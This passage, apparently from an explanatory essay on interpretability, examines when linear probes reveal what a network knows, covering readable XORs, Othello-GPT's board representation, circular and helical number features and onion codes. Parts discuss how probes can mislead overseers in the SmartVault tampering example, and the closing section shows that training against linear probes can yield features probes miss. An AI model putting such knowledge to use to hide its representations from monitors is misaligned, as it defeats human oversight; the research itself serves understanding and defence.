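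Many researchers believe that only a few features are usually true at any one time in a language model. Under that assumption, Hänni and colleagues proved that a single layer with random weights makes the AND of every pair of features linearly readable. The number of neurons it needs grows only as a power of the logarithm of the number of features. Once AND is readable, so is XOR, because a XOR b equals a + b − 2·(a AND b). This doesn't contradict Ghorbani and colleagues, whose result is for inputs that all vary at once.

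It is unclear how much the theorem implies for layers of realistic size. In a related construction by Hänni and colleagues, the width grows with the eighth power of the logarithm of the number of features, which is about 50 million for 10,000 features. This is only an upper bound from a proof, and actual layers may need far fewer neurons.

### At most one more step

Defenders of linear probes can accept all of this and still reasonably reply that a probe computes only a weighted sum with a threshold, as a single artificial neuron does. Whatever a linear probe infers, one extra neuron could infer from the same activations. With random features, the network does the nonlinear computation, whether or not it was trained to, and the probe adds only the final sum. So if a linear probe succeeds, the network was at most one step away from the answer. Järviniemi considered that close enough for a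 question as hard as factoring.

In the example of the three clues, however, the one step is the whole inference. The network represents the evidence but not the conclusion, and its forecasts may not reflect the tampering that the probe detects. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) grade claims about a feature on a scale from its presence in the activations to an explanation of the network's computation. They place the claims that a successful probe can support near the bottom, and require interventions on the network for claims near the top.

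A single step can also contain a lot of knowledge. A linear probe on 5,120 activations has 5,121 adjustable numbers, and the labelled examples determine their values. If the network never connected skipped timestamps with tampering, the probe learned that they are a sign of it, and how strong a sign, from the people who labelled the footage. The probe would then weigh each clue according to the cases those people could judge.

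## Do networks hold combinations of features that they have no use for?

A linear probe can't compute an XOR itself, so if it finds one in a network's activations, the network must have combined the two features somewhere. But this doesn't show that the network computed the XOR because it needed it. In January 2024 Sam Marks, an AI safety researcher, used probes to look for combinations that a language model should have no use for, and they found them almost perfectly.

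### Alice, Bob and "not"

The experiment came out of a disagreement over a study of unsupervised truth probes. Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind, had suggested that a language model may store the XOR of two features even when the XOR has no obvious use. Marks thought this was absurd and set out to refute it.

Marks took 1,500 statements such as "The city of Calgary is in Canada" and the negation of each. He put "Alice:" in front of half the statements and their negations, and "Bob:" in front of the rest. He fed them to Llama-2-13B and recorded the layer 14 activations at the final full stop. Each input has three yes/no features: whether it starts with "Alice", whether it contains "not", and whether it is true. He trained linear probes for these features and their XORs on 80% of the inputs, and tested them on the rest.

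The probes for "Alice XOR not" were almost always right. Such a probe must output yes for "Alice: The city of Bangkok is in Thailand" and "Bob: The city of Chicago is not in the United States", and no for both if the names are swapped. Memorising cities can't explain the result, because a statement and its negation always have opposite values of this XOR.

The probes also found the XOR of "true" and "not", but this is less surprising. A negated statement is true when the city is not in the country, so the XOR of "true" and "not" is equivalent to whether the city is in the country. Judging the statement requires that fact. There is no comparable reason to combine "not" with the speaker's name. Shah replied that a model might routinely combine "not" with everything, since negation changes the meaning of whatever it applies to. Another of Marks's results is harder to explain this way. He had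 also fed the model random text followed by "true" or "false" and then "banana" or "shed", and a linear probe could read the XOR of "true" and "banana".

In the first of two further tests, Marks subtracted the average activations of the negated statements from the activations of each negated statement, and did the same for the statements without "not". This centring removes the difference between the two group averages, so a linear probe can no longer detect whether a statement contains "not". The probes could still detect "Alice XOR not", so the XOR must have its own direction, separate from the one for "not".

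In the second, he shuffled the numbers within each of the model's weight matrices, which destroys what the model has learned but keeps the overall statistics of the weights. Probes on the shuffled model could still detect "Alice" and "not", but their accuracy on the XOR did not exceed 75%, the score a probe gets by computing OR. So the readable XOR depends on something training put into the network.

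The effect is not universal. Another researcher tested the XOR of "Alice" and the sentiment of an Amazon review on a different model, using 100,000 reviews. Probes for the two separate features scored above 90%, but probes for the XOR scored no more than about 75% at any layer. The researcher described the result as preliminary. In Pythia-70M, a very small language model, others found that the XOR rose above 75% only in the last layer, and at only one of the points in training they checked. The first XOR may have been so much easier to find because a speaker's name and the word "not" are single words that the model can detect immediately, while sentiment takes more processing to extract.

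### Four corners of a tetrahedron

Shah's argument for expecting XORs was geometric. Suppose a network uses one dimension for a, one for b and one for their XOR, with 1 for yes and −1 for no. The four possible inputs then sit at these points:

- neither: (−1, −1, −1)
- only a: (1, −1, 1)
- only b: (−1, 1, 1)
- both: (1, 1, −1)

Any two of these points differ in exactly two coordinates, so they are all the same distance apart and form a regular tetrahedron. A plane can separate any one corner from the other three, or any two from the other two, so a linear probe can compute all 16 Boolean functions of a and b. One extra dimension gives the later layers access to any function of the two features that might be useful, and Shah thought this could be why networks learn to add it.

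The tetrahedron doesn't have to be regular. If the third coordinate were 0.1 or −0.1 instead of 1 or −1, the four points would lie almost in a plane, but a probe could still read the XOR from the third coordinate, as long as nothing else moved the activations by as much as 0.1 in that direction. So finding an XOR with a linear probe shows only that the four points don't lie in one plane, which means that adding "not" changes the activations a little differently for Alice than for Bob.

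Marks worried that networks might hold a huge number of such combinations. If every pair of readable features has a readable XOR, then the XORs of those XORs are readable too, and 20 features would give over a million combinations. No layer of realistic size could hold them all when there are many features, because a theorem by Jürgen Forster implies that making every XOR of n features linearly readable takes at least about 2^(n/2) dimensions. For 25 features that is 5,793, more than the 5,120 activations in a layer of Llama-2-13B. The model therefore can't hold all the longer combinations, though it may well hold XORs of many pairs.

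### Where the extra dimension could come from

The simplest explanation is interference between computations that share parts of the network. Suppose two attention heads, the components that copy information between tokens, both copy "Alice" to the final full stop, and each writes a 1 in its own dimension. The second head also copies "not". When both words are present, it divides its attention between them and writes only 0.8 for "Alice". A third dimension holds 1 if the statement contains "not" and 0 otherwise.

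| Input | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | −9x₁ + 10x₂ + x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bob, no "not" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Alice, no "not" | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Bob, "not" | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Alice, "not" | 1 | 0.8 | 1 | 0 |

The weighted sum in the last column is exactly the XOR, though no part of this network is meant to compute it. The probe recovers it by magnifying a small disturbance in the second head, and the large weights would magnify any noise there too. If this also happens in language models, XORs should vary much less than the features they come from, and small models should have them too. Marks found that XORs do vary much less, but the results from Pythia-70M only weakly support the prediction about small models.

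Marks leaned towards a different explanation. A model may compute many features for other purposes that happen to correlate slightly with "Alice and not", and a probe can add them up into a good signal. The shuffled model computes nothing useful, so its failure fits this explanation. But Marks was uneasy about it, because near-perfect accuracy would require either a great many such features or a few with very little noise, and it is hard to see why a model would have so many for an arbitrary pair of words.

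A third possibility is that the early layers compute many combinations in case the later layers need them. Which ones are needed depends on the text, so it could be useful to have many available and use only some, much as a reservoir computer does. If so, XORs should become scarcer when researchers train a model to use few active neurons or compress it into a smaller one.

Random mixing alone seems too weak to make XORs readable. In another informal test, a researcher passed vectors of 1s and −1s through ten random layers and could read XORs from the result only when the input contained many copies of each feature. This agrees with the theorems on random features, because copies add neurons that respond to a feature without adding independent inputs. Transformers store many features redundantly, though perhaps not as redundantly as the test required.

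Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, followed up on the question with a network small enough to analyze in detail. It has 100 yes/no inputs, three of which are on at a time, and 1,000 ReLU neurons. Newgas trained it so that a linear readout could give the AND of every pair of inputs. The trained neurons typically gave each input a weight of about 0.1 or about −0.25, apparently at random. For any two inputs, this produces four kinds of neuron: A has the positive weight on both, B₁ only on the first, B₂ only on the second, and C on neither. With a constant of 0.05 and no other inputs on, they respond as follows.

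| Inputs on | A | B₁ | B₂ | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| First only | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| Second only | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Both | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The sum 4(A + C − B₁ − B₂) is 1 when both inputs are on and 0 otherwise, which is the AND that the network learned to provide. Another weighted sum of the same neurons, (20/3)(B₁ + B₂ − 2C), gives the XOR, which is 1 when exactly one input is on and which the network was not trained to provide. Other weighted sums give every other function of the two inputs.

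This explains why a network that needs some logic on two features would also have their XOR, but not why it would have the XOR of unrelated features, as in "true XOR banana". *Computational Superposition in a Toy Model of the U-AND Problem*, an earlier account of the same network, suggests an answer. Each readout averages over all the neurons to reduce noise, so the network may perform two unrelated logical tasks better if they share one large set of neurons than if each has its own. The shared neurons would then mix the inputs of both tasks, and a probe could read the XOR of a feature from one task and a feature from the other.

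That is a plausible mechanism, but nobody has yet shown that it operates in Marks's case. Newgas's network receives clean, separate inputs, and when 10 or more of the 100 were on at once, it tended to learn cruder solutions, such as adding the two inputs together. The network also gave similar readouts when Newgas froze its first layer at random weights, whereas Marks's shuffled model had no readable XOR. The shuffled model, which has 13 billion parameters, may have been too noisy for the XOR to be read.

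### Mixed selectivity in the brain

Neuroscientists observed the same phenomenon earlier and call it mixed selectivity. *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks* (Rigotti, Barak and colleagues, 2013) describes neurons in the prefrontal cortex that respond to mixtures of several aspects of a task. When the mixing is nonlinear, the brain's responses to different conditions spread out over many dimensions, like the corners of the tetrahedron, and a downstream neuron that only takes weighted sums can learn many rules from them.

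In *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex* (Wójcik, Stroud and colleagues, 2026), two macaques saw a colour and then a shape, and the XOR of the two determined whether a reward followed. Blue squares and green diamonds brought a reward, while blue diamonds and green squares did not. Recordings from 376 neurons began in the first session, when the rule was new. In the earliest of four stages of learning, linear decoders could already read the colour, the shape and the XOR. By the last stage, colour and shape had become harder to decode, but decoding of the XOR showed no significant change, even though the animals increasingly broke off trials that would bring no reward. The XOR decoder's accuracy would therefore have been little help in judging whether the monkeys had learned the rule. However, the first stage covers several sessions, so they may have learned part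 of the rule during it.

Mixing features can also be useful when there is no rule to learn. Johnston, Palmer and Freedman showed in *Nonlinear mixed selectivity supports reliable neural computation* (2020) that encoding features in combination can help unreliable neurons transmit information reliably. If artificial networks benefit similarly, a combination could have a function in the network without being a conclusion the network has reached.

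### How a stray XOR affects other probes

Readable XORs also interfere with probes for other features. Suppose a researcher trains a probe for feature a on data in which b is always false. When b is false, a XOR b is the same as a, so both directions predict the labels perfectly. The training data don't distinguish between the two directions, and the probe uses both.

Suppose the network stores a with strength s and the XOR of a and b with strength t, with true coded as 1 and false as −1. On the training data, where b is false, an input has coordinates (s, t) along the two directions if a is true and (−s, −t) if a is false. Logistic regression finds weights proportional to (s, t), which gives scores of s² + t² and −(s² + t²). If b is true in new data, the XOR coordinate changes sign, so an input where a is true has coordinates (s, −t) and scores s² − t².

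If the two strengths are equal, this score is zero for every input, and the probe can only guess. Marks pointed out that this should happen with any feature that was constant in training, however irrelevant. For example, a probe trained on film reviews would fail on product reviews. In practice, linear probes often work reasonably well on new data, so the strengths can't normally be equal.

The predicted effect is much milder if the network stores basic features more strongly than their XORs. With s = 1 and t = 0.5, the score falls from 1.25 to 0.75, which still has the right sign. Shah replied to Marks that the probe might get every new input right, with somewhat less confidence. Noise would still cause some errors at this lower confidence.

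Marks's data support the difference in strength. He used principal component analysis, which ranks directions by how much the activations vary along them. "Not" lay along the first direction and "Alice" along the third, while their XOR became visible only from about the sixth. In Newgas's network, a probe would also tend to favour an input over an XOR, but for a different reason. Reading the XOR takes larger weights, which the usual penalties discourage, though some choices of penalty can reverse this preference.

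The transfer tests also fit this. Marks trained a truth probe on Alice's statements and it worked on Bob's, but a probe trained on statements without "not" did much worse on negated ones. The XOR of "true" and "not" indicates whether the city is in the country, so it is useful for the model to store it strongly. A probe that relied on this XOR would give wrong answers on negated statements.

Strength can't separate the features a network uses from its by-products, because a weak direction can carry a feature that the network relies on completely. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained small networks to output two features of 32 binary inputs. The easy one was the value of a single input, and the hard one was whether an odd number of four other inputs were on, which is an XOR of four features.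 The networks learned both perfectly. Yet in the layer just before the output, the easy feature accounted for over 50% of the variance and the hard one for only about 5%, according to Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Representation biases*. This gap arises partly because networks learn easy features first, though training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap without closing it. It also arises because an XOR can be built from simpler functions in several ways, and a network that mixes them spreads the feature over more directions.

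### By-products as answers

A linear probe may be unsound because it can pick up a by-product of the network's computations rather than the network's conclusion. Suppose the predictor in the SmartVault tracks whether the door sensor reads "open" and whether the footage shows an open door. The XOR of the two is true when they disagree, which is a good sign of tampering. If the predictor's computations interfere slightly, a linear probe trained on labelled cases of tampering could learn to read the disagreement, even if the predictor never compares the sensor with the footage. The probe would be accurate, and its designers might reasonably but wrongly conclude that the predictor had detected the tampering.

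The same can happen with ordinary text. In a common test, a model reads a review and then judges whether the claim "The sentiment of this review is positive" is correct. A model that had only detected the word "great" in the review and the word "positive" in the claim might also represent their XOR by accident. A probe could use this XOR to judge whether the two words match, and so do well on the test even if the model had not understood the review. Linear probes can therefore use chance combinations of clues as well as the clues themselves, so they can make a wider range of inferences on their own.

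One way to look beyond decodability is to train a probe under some conditions and test it under others. Fascianelli, Battista and colleagues (2024), in *Neural representational geometries reflect behavioral differences in monkeys and recurrent neural networks*, did this with two monkeys that followed visual cues telling them to repeat their last choice or switch. Both performed equally well, and linear decoders could read the rule from both while the cue was visible. But during that period, a decoder trained on some conditions worked on the others only in the second monkey. In the first, it generalized this way only after the cue had disappeared. The first monkey may have been responding to the individual pictures, and its reaction times also differed from the second's. A probe for an accidental XOR should often fail such a test, but failure doesn't prove that the animal or network lacks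 a working solution, since the first monkey still did the task well.

Changing the activations is a more direct test of use, but the probe's direction may be the wrong one to change. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) compared two ways of finding directions that distinguish three types of failure on medical questions. The two sets of directions classified the failures with similar accuracy (51.2% and 51.5%) but were quite different. If changing the activations along one direction has no effect on the output, the network may still be using the same information along another.

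## Why did linear probes first fail on a network that plays Othello?

Linear probes can mislead when they fail as well as when they succeed. The best-known failure involves Othello-GPT, a small transformer that predicts moves in the board game Othello. Linear probes later succeeded on the same network with different labels, and people now cite the case both for and against them.

### Two studies of one network

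In Othello, two players place black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap one or more of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs change colour. A disc can change colour many times, so a list of moves doesn't directly show who holds which square.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million games of random legal moves. Its input was only the names of the squares played, with no description of the board. Its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time. Memorising games can't explain this, because a copy trained without one of the four possible opening moves still erred only 0.02% of the time.

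To find out whether the network tracks the board, Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong on 20.4% to 23.1% of squares, depending on the layer. That was only slightly better than linear probes on an untrained network, which were wrong on 26.7% to 28.9%. MLP probes were wrong on 11.3% of squares at the first layer and 1.7% at the seventh. On the untrained network, the MLP probes' error never fell below 25%.

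Li and colleagues then picked a square, adjusted the activations until the MLP probe classified it as being in a different state, and let the network continue its computation. Its top predictions averaged 0.12 errors when compared with the legal moves on the edited board, down from 2.68 without the edit. The edits worked even for boards that no legal game can reach. Li and colleagues concluded that the representation of the board appeared to be "nonlinear in an essential way".

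Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, used the same network but labeled each disc "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "theirs" if it belonged to the opponent. With these labels, linear probes reached 99% accuracy at layer 4 and 99.6% at layer 6. With the old labels, their linear probes never got above 75.0%, while MLP probes reached 98.7%. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, trained their own version of the network and found the same gap.

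The idea for the new labels came from looking inside the network. In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, Nanda describes a neuron that seemed to respond to a white disc on D1 and a black disc on E2 when black was to move, and to the reverse when white was to move. C0, D1 and E2 lie on a diagonal, so in both cases the player to move could place a disc on C0 and trap the opponent's disc on D1. The neuron's behaviour looks much simpler when the discs are labelled "mine" and "theirs" instead of black and white.

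### Colour as an XOR

Let m be +1 if a disc is mine and −1 if it is theirs, and let t be +1 if black is to move and −1 if white is. A disc is black exactly when m and t are equal. This is the negation of XOR, so no linear probe can compute a disc's colour from m and t.

An MLP probe can compute it with just two ReLU neurons, as the last three columns show.

| To move (t) | Disc (m) | Colour | ReLU(m + t) | ReLU(−m − t) | Sum − 1 |
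|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black (+1) | Mine (+1) | Black | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Black (+1) | Theirs (−1) | White | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| White (−1) | Mine (+1) | White | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| White (−1) | Theirs (−1) | Black | 0 | 2 | 1 |

Nanda suggested, as speculation, that Li and colleagues' MLP probe had learned to do something like this.

The linear probes' scores fit this account. A linear probe can tell empty squares from occupied ones almost perfectly after the network's first attention heads, because a square stays occupied once someone has played there. About 53% of squares are empty. A probe that recognised all of these and guessed the colour of every disc would be right on 53% + 47%/2 = 76.5% of squares. In both studies, the linear probes for black and white scored between 74% and 80% after the first layer, so they had learned little or nothing about colour.

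A linear probe could get three of the four rows in the table right, but training doesn't produce such a probe because it penalizes confident mistakes heavily. If the four rows are equally common, the total penalty is lowest when both weights are zero and the probe gives each colour a probability of 50%.

### Does the network know the colour?

There are three ways to describe what the network knows:

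- It knows each disc's colour, and the linear probe missed it.
- It knows only whose disc it is, and the MLP probe worked out the colour.
- It knows the colour implicitly, because it holds both m and t and is one step away from combining them.

Li and colleagues' results seem to support the view that the network stores colour, but they would also occur if it stored only m and t. The MLP probe could be accurate by combining m with t. It would fail on an untrained network because such a network doesn't compute m. Edits based on the probe would still change the moves, because the player to move stays the same during an edit, so turning a black disc white also changes whose disc it is. An edit guided by colour would therefore change m, which determines the legal moves.

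Nanda also trained one linear probe on positions with black to move and another on positions with white to move. Both could tell black discs from white ones almost perfectly, but they pointed in nearly opposite directions. They would have pointed the same way if the network stored colour along a single direction. We should expect opposite directions if the network's direction stands for "mine", because black discs are "mine" only when black is to move. Working out colour from "mine" requires combining it nonlinearly with whose turn it is, and sorting the positions by player removes the need for that step.

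The rules also favour relative colours. If every disc changes colour and the other player is to move, the legal moves stay the same. Knowing the colours therefore can't help the network predict legal moves if it already knows which discs belong to the player to move and which belong to the opponent. For Christiano and colleagues, one informal sign that a predictor knows a fact is that tracking it improves the predictor's forecasts. That sign is present for ownership but missing for colour.

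Interventions show that the network uses ownership. Nanda and colleagues flipped discs by adding the probe's direction for "mine" or "theirs" to the activations. This left an average of 0.10 errors, about as few as Li and colleagues' more complicated edits. In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) found that short rules about which squares are mine, yours or empty predicted the activity of 913 of the 2,048 neurons in layer 5 well. When they replaced such neurons with the output of these rules, the network still predicted legal moves accurately. Ownership is therefore enough to describe these neurons, but colour could also play a role, because they didn't test rules about black and white.

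The network must also represent t in some form, because the MLP probe found the colour and m alone gives no information about it. Many of the network's attention heads attend only to every other move, which suggests that the network distinguishes odd turns from even ones. In most games black moves on odd turns, but a player who has no legal move must skip a turn, and the input doesn't mark skipped turns. Garg (2026) found in *How High Is 0.6?* that the network still chose a legal move 98.67% of the time after a skipped turn, compared with 99.94% overall. It must therefore usually infer from the game that the same player moves again.

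More recently, *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) showed that linear probes can distinguish moves made out of turn from other illegal moves. This is weaker evidence than it seems that the network tracks whose turn it is, because a move out of turn would trap the current player's discs between the opponent's. The network can recognise such a move without knowing whether the current player is black or white.

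The view that the network stores colour directly therefore has the least support. The other two views agree about what the network contains and differ only on whether a fact that takes one more step to derive counts as known.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) warns that the MLP probe, rather than the network, may have computed the board, but *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) takes the probe's success and the edits as good evidence that the network has an internal model of the board. Garg's comparison supports the second view. He trained a separate predictor on simple facts about each game, such as who had played on a square and how long ago, but not on which discs had flipped. It was right on 80% of squares, better than the linear probe for black and white (74%). The linear probe for mine and theirs reached 99%, so the network must have tracked most of the flips,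 and the MLP probe only had to account for whose turn it was.

In Othello, one step converts an answer that the network has already computed into different terms, whereas in the SmartVault example the probe made the whole inference in one step by combining three clues about tampering.

### When the labels are wrong

A linear probe may fail only because the researchers' labels differ from the categories the network uses. Black and white seemed the obvious labels because people see black and white discs. Nanda and colleagues call this the danger of "projecting our preconceptions".

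They illustrate this with gravity, which depends on the square of the distance between two objects. Suppose a network that predicts gravitational forces has a neuron that outputs the squared distance, so distances of 1, 2 and 3 give outputs of 1, 4 and 9. No linear probe on this neuron can recover all three distances exactly, but a linear probe can recover their squares exactly. We can say that the network represents distance nonlinearly or that it represents squared distance linearly, depending on which quantity we choose to name.

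Nanda's separate probes suggest a way to check for this problem. If a linear probe fails, researchers can split the data by a second feature and fit a new probe to each part. If both new probes succeed but point in opposite directions, the original label is probably an XOR of the second feature and something the network stores linearly. But researchers have to guess the second feature. In Othello, the player to move was a natural candidate, at least in hindsight. A language model may have thousands of candidates, and some may be features nobody has named.

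Even "mine" and "theirs" may not be the most basic labels. An ordinary linear probe for the whole board learns 192 directions, one for each of the three states of each of the 64 squares. In *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) built these directions from one set of vectors for the squares and another for the three states. Their probe also reached 99% accuracy, with just over half as many parameters, and a larger version reproduced the ordinary probe's directions almost exactly. So the network may represent "my disc on F5" as a combination of a square and an owner. The new probe shows how the directions are related, but it is still linear in the activations, so it doesn't read anything that an ordinary linear probe would miss.

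### Can relabelling rescue any hypothesis?

The Othello result helped to popularise the linear representation hypothesis, but it also shows how hard the hypothesis is to refute. If a linear probe fails, a defender can always reply that the researchers chose the wrong feature. The weak version of the hypothesis says only that networks represent some features linearly. In their survey of the hypothesis, Lee and colleagues object that defenders can explain away any counterexample to this version through "post hoc redefinition of features".

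The hypothesis is trivial unless we limit which labels count as features, because a linear probe can perfectly read any weighted sum of the activations.

The relabelling in Othello was more than an excuse for the failed probes, because it led to predictions that could have turned out wrong. Before Nanda's result, the interpretability researcher Chris Olah had predicted that the MLP probe was computing the colours from an underlying linear representation. Martin Wattenberg, a co-author of both Othello studies, had expected the representation to be truly nonlinear. With the new labels, researchers could also edit the board by adding a single vector, and the labels worked on networks that others trained later.

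Lee and colleagues propose that anyone who claims a linear representation should specify the network, layer, feature, data and acceptable error. By this standard, Othello-GPT gives two clear results. At layer 6, on random legal games, it represents ownership linearly but not colour.

They also want researchers to say whether they are claiming that a feature is linearly readable or that the network uses it. This matters because Hazineh and colleagues found that linear probes could read much of the board in a one-layer network, but editing the network's activations along the probe's directions didn't change the moves as it should have. In their eight-layer network, edits at the last two layers had almost no effect, although the probes there were among the most accurate.

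A better label helps someone who wants an answer from the network only if they can translate it back into their own question. This is easy in Othello because anyone can see whose turn it is. Researchers can also calculate the true board for every position, so they can test as many labels as they like. The owner of the SmartVault wants to know whether the diamond is still there, but can check new labels only against cases that people can judge.

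## Which facts that networks use do linear probes miss?

In Othello-GPT, linear probes failed because of the researchers' labels and worked once the researchers chose better ones. Linear probes would be incomplete in a way that is harder to fix if networks stored facts in forms that no weighted sum can read, whatever the labels. A fact counts as a real miss only if linear probes fail to read it and the network uses it. Researchers have found candidates in features that lie on curves, in the sizes of vectors, in relations between vectors, and in layers with more features than dimensions, but few clearly meet both conditions.

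### Days on a circle

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025) searched the language models GPT-2 and Mistral 7B for features that need more than one dimension. They used sparse autoencoders, which break activations into sums of a few directions from a large dictionary, and grouped the directions that pointed similar ways. Some groups formed circles, with the days of the week in calendar order on one and the months on another.

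A straight line crosses a circle at most twice, so a linear probe that has only the circle to work with can only split the days into two unbroken runs. It can separate Monday from the other six days, or the weekend from the working week, but not Monday, Wednesday and Friday from the rest, because that answer changes six times around the circle and a line allows only two changes. On that question, the probe can get at most five of the seven days right, for example by answering yes from Monday to Friday. A linear probe on the circle can fit 44 of the 128 ways to label seven days yes or no, according to Cover's formula.

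Linear probes have a similar problem with numerical questions. If we number the days 1 to 7 from Monday to Sunday, a weighted sum of the circle's two coordinates can account for at most 66% of the variation in those numbers, because they drop from 7 to 1 between Sunday and Monday, where the circle has no break.

To find out whether models use the circles, Engels and colleagues gave them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B got 31 of 49 day questions and 125 of 144 month questions right, and Llama 3 8B got 29 and 143. They then replaced the point on the circle with the point for a different day or month, and set everything else in that token's activations to its average over all the prompts. In the early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation vector did. GPT-2 has the circles too, but it seems unable to calculate with them, since it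 got only 8 of the 49 day questions and 10 of the 144 month questions right, about as many as guessing would give.

The larger models use their circles, but linear probes don't really miss them. Engels and colleagues located each circle with two linear probes that had numerical targets, the cosine and sine of the angle. Seven yes/no probes, one for each day, would also identify the day, and anyone could then check whether it is Monday, Wednesday or Friday. The activations for the word "Monday" also contain more than the circle. In six or more dimensions, a linear probe can split seven points in general position any way, so a single probe on the full vector might well answer that question directly, failing only if the activations contained just the circle.

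### Numbers on a helix

Language models' representations of numbers have a more elaborate shape. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied how three language models add two numbers between 0 and 99. They modelled the activations for a number a as a weighted sum of a and the cosine and sine of 2πa/T, for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100. The circle with period 10 follows the last digit, and the part with period 2 alternates between even and odd numbers. They call the whole structure a generalized helix because a circle combined with a linear increase makes a helix.

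Most of their tests used GPT-J, an older model that gets 80.5% of these sums right. They replaced the activations at the first number with the helix's approximation of a different number, and measured how much the score of the new correct answer rose. At the most effective layer, it rose by 7.21 with the helix, 8.34 with the other number's real activations, and 3.09 with a polynomial that had as many terms. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect. Removing the helix's dimensions hurt the model about as much as removing the whole vector. The network clearly uses the helix for addition. But on three of five other numerical tasks, the helix did worse than a general-purpose approximation of the same size, so the activations probably hold further structure.

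A linear probe for the size of a number would score very well and still give a misleading picture. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a straight line to GPT-J's representations of 0 to 99 and got an R² of 0.997. But when they added numbers along that line, they got fewer than 20% of the sums with answers below 100 right, while GPT-J gets more than 80% right. A tiny error in position is enough to turn 56 into 57, so even a nearly perfect fit is too imprecise for exact arithmetic.

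The circles help because they spread neighbouring numbers apart. Suppose a readout scores each number from 0 to 99 as a candidate answer, by how well its point lines up with the activations. With only the circle of period 100, the right answer scores 1 and its neighbours score 0.998. With all four periods at equal strength, the right answer scores 4 and the next-highest score is 3.81, for the numbers 10 above and 10 below, so the gap is almost a hundred times wider. GPT-J's mistakes are consistent with this, since when it gives a wrong number, it is off by exactly 10 about 74% of the time.

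As with the days, a researcher who knows which periods to look for can read each circle with two weighted sums. A linear probe can add two numbers along a line by itself, so finding a line for a + b doesn't show that the network added them. The circle is better evidence, because a linear probe can't add two angles: cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b, which contains products. If the probe finds the circle for a + b, something in the network must have combined the two numbers. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the models use this identity, but they couldn't isolate the step.

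### Position stored as size

The clearest failure of linear probes comes from much smaller networks. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained recurrent networks to read up to nine random symbols from a set of 30 and then repeat them in order. The network has to hold the whole sequence in one vector, its state. As it repeats the sequence, each symbol it writes becomes its next input.

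The smallest networks gave every symbol one direction, whatever its position, and marked the position by the length of the vector. A simplified version with two symbols, +1 and −1, fits into a single number. Multiply the first symbol by 1, the second by 0.4 and the third by 0.16, and add the results. The sequence +, −, + becomes

1 − 0.4 + 0.16 = 0.76

The total is positive, so the first symbol is +. Subtracting its contribution of 1 leaves −0.24, so the second is −. Adding back 0.4 leaves 0.16, so the third is +. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation, because the network can read each symbol only after peeling off the ones before it.

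A linear probe on this number can only compare it with a threshold. Over the eight possible sequences, it can get the first symbol right every time, the second at most 75% of the time, and the third at most 62.5%. In the real networks, the results depended heavily on the size of the state.

| Numbers in the state | 64 | 128 | 256 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network's own accuracy | 97% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
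| Linear probe | 1% | 31% | 89% | 99% |
| MLP probe | 4% | 55% | 98% | 100% |
| Probe that peels | 97% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The MLP probe barely outperformed the linear one on the smallest of these networks. A more expressive probe doesn't help if it has the wrong form, so the failure of both kinds of probe doesn't show that the information is absent.

Csordás and colleagues also showed that the network uses the code. They took the difference between the vectors for two symbols, scaled it for a given position and added it to the state. With 64 numbers in the state, the network then repeated the edited sequence correctly 87% of the time, compared with 21% without the right scaling. Edits that assumed a separate linear subspace for each position never worked on this network.

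This case passes both tests, but it needs special conditions. Thirty symbols in nine positions make 270 combinations, which is a lot for a state of 64 numbers. Larger networks gave each position its own subspace. The code also relies on feedback. A linear probe reached 89% on networks of the same size that were trained without receiving their own output. The network can also retrieve the symbols only in order, which suits repetition but few other tasks.

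The network's output layer is itself a weighted sum followed by a softmax, so the network can write the third symbol only once that symbol has become linearly readable. A linear probe applied at every step should therefore be able to read each symbol just before it appears, but the probe misses information that the network is still storing. This limitation matters in the SmartVault, where the predictor might hold a fact about the diamond for a long time and never output it.

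A network can also put two unrelated facts on one axis by using the size of the value as well as its sign. An AI safety course gave its students a puzzle about a small classifier that detects eight properties of a text. Linear probes on one layer's 64 activations could read seven of the properties almost perfectly. For the eighth, whether the text mentions a country, a linear probe had an AUROC of 0.49 and an MLP probe had 0.99. One student found that the network had reused the axis for food. The sign of the value on that axis showed whether the text mentioned food, and a value close to zero meant that it mentioned a country. The later layers get all their information about the text from this layer, so the classifier must use this code to detect countries.

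The puzzle's designers may have arranged this deliberately, but the student then showed how it can arise in training. He trained a similar classifier and penalized it whenever a linear probe could find the country feature in two of its activations, without specifying what shape the feature should take. A linear probe there ended up with an AUROC of 0.52 and an MLP probe with 0.97, while the classifier still detected countries 95% of the time. Developers who train a model against its own linear probes may therefore end up with features that linear probes miss.

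### Relations between two vectors

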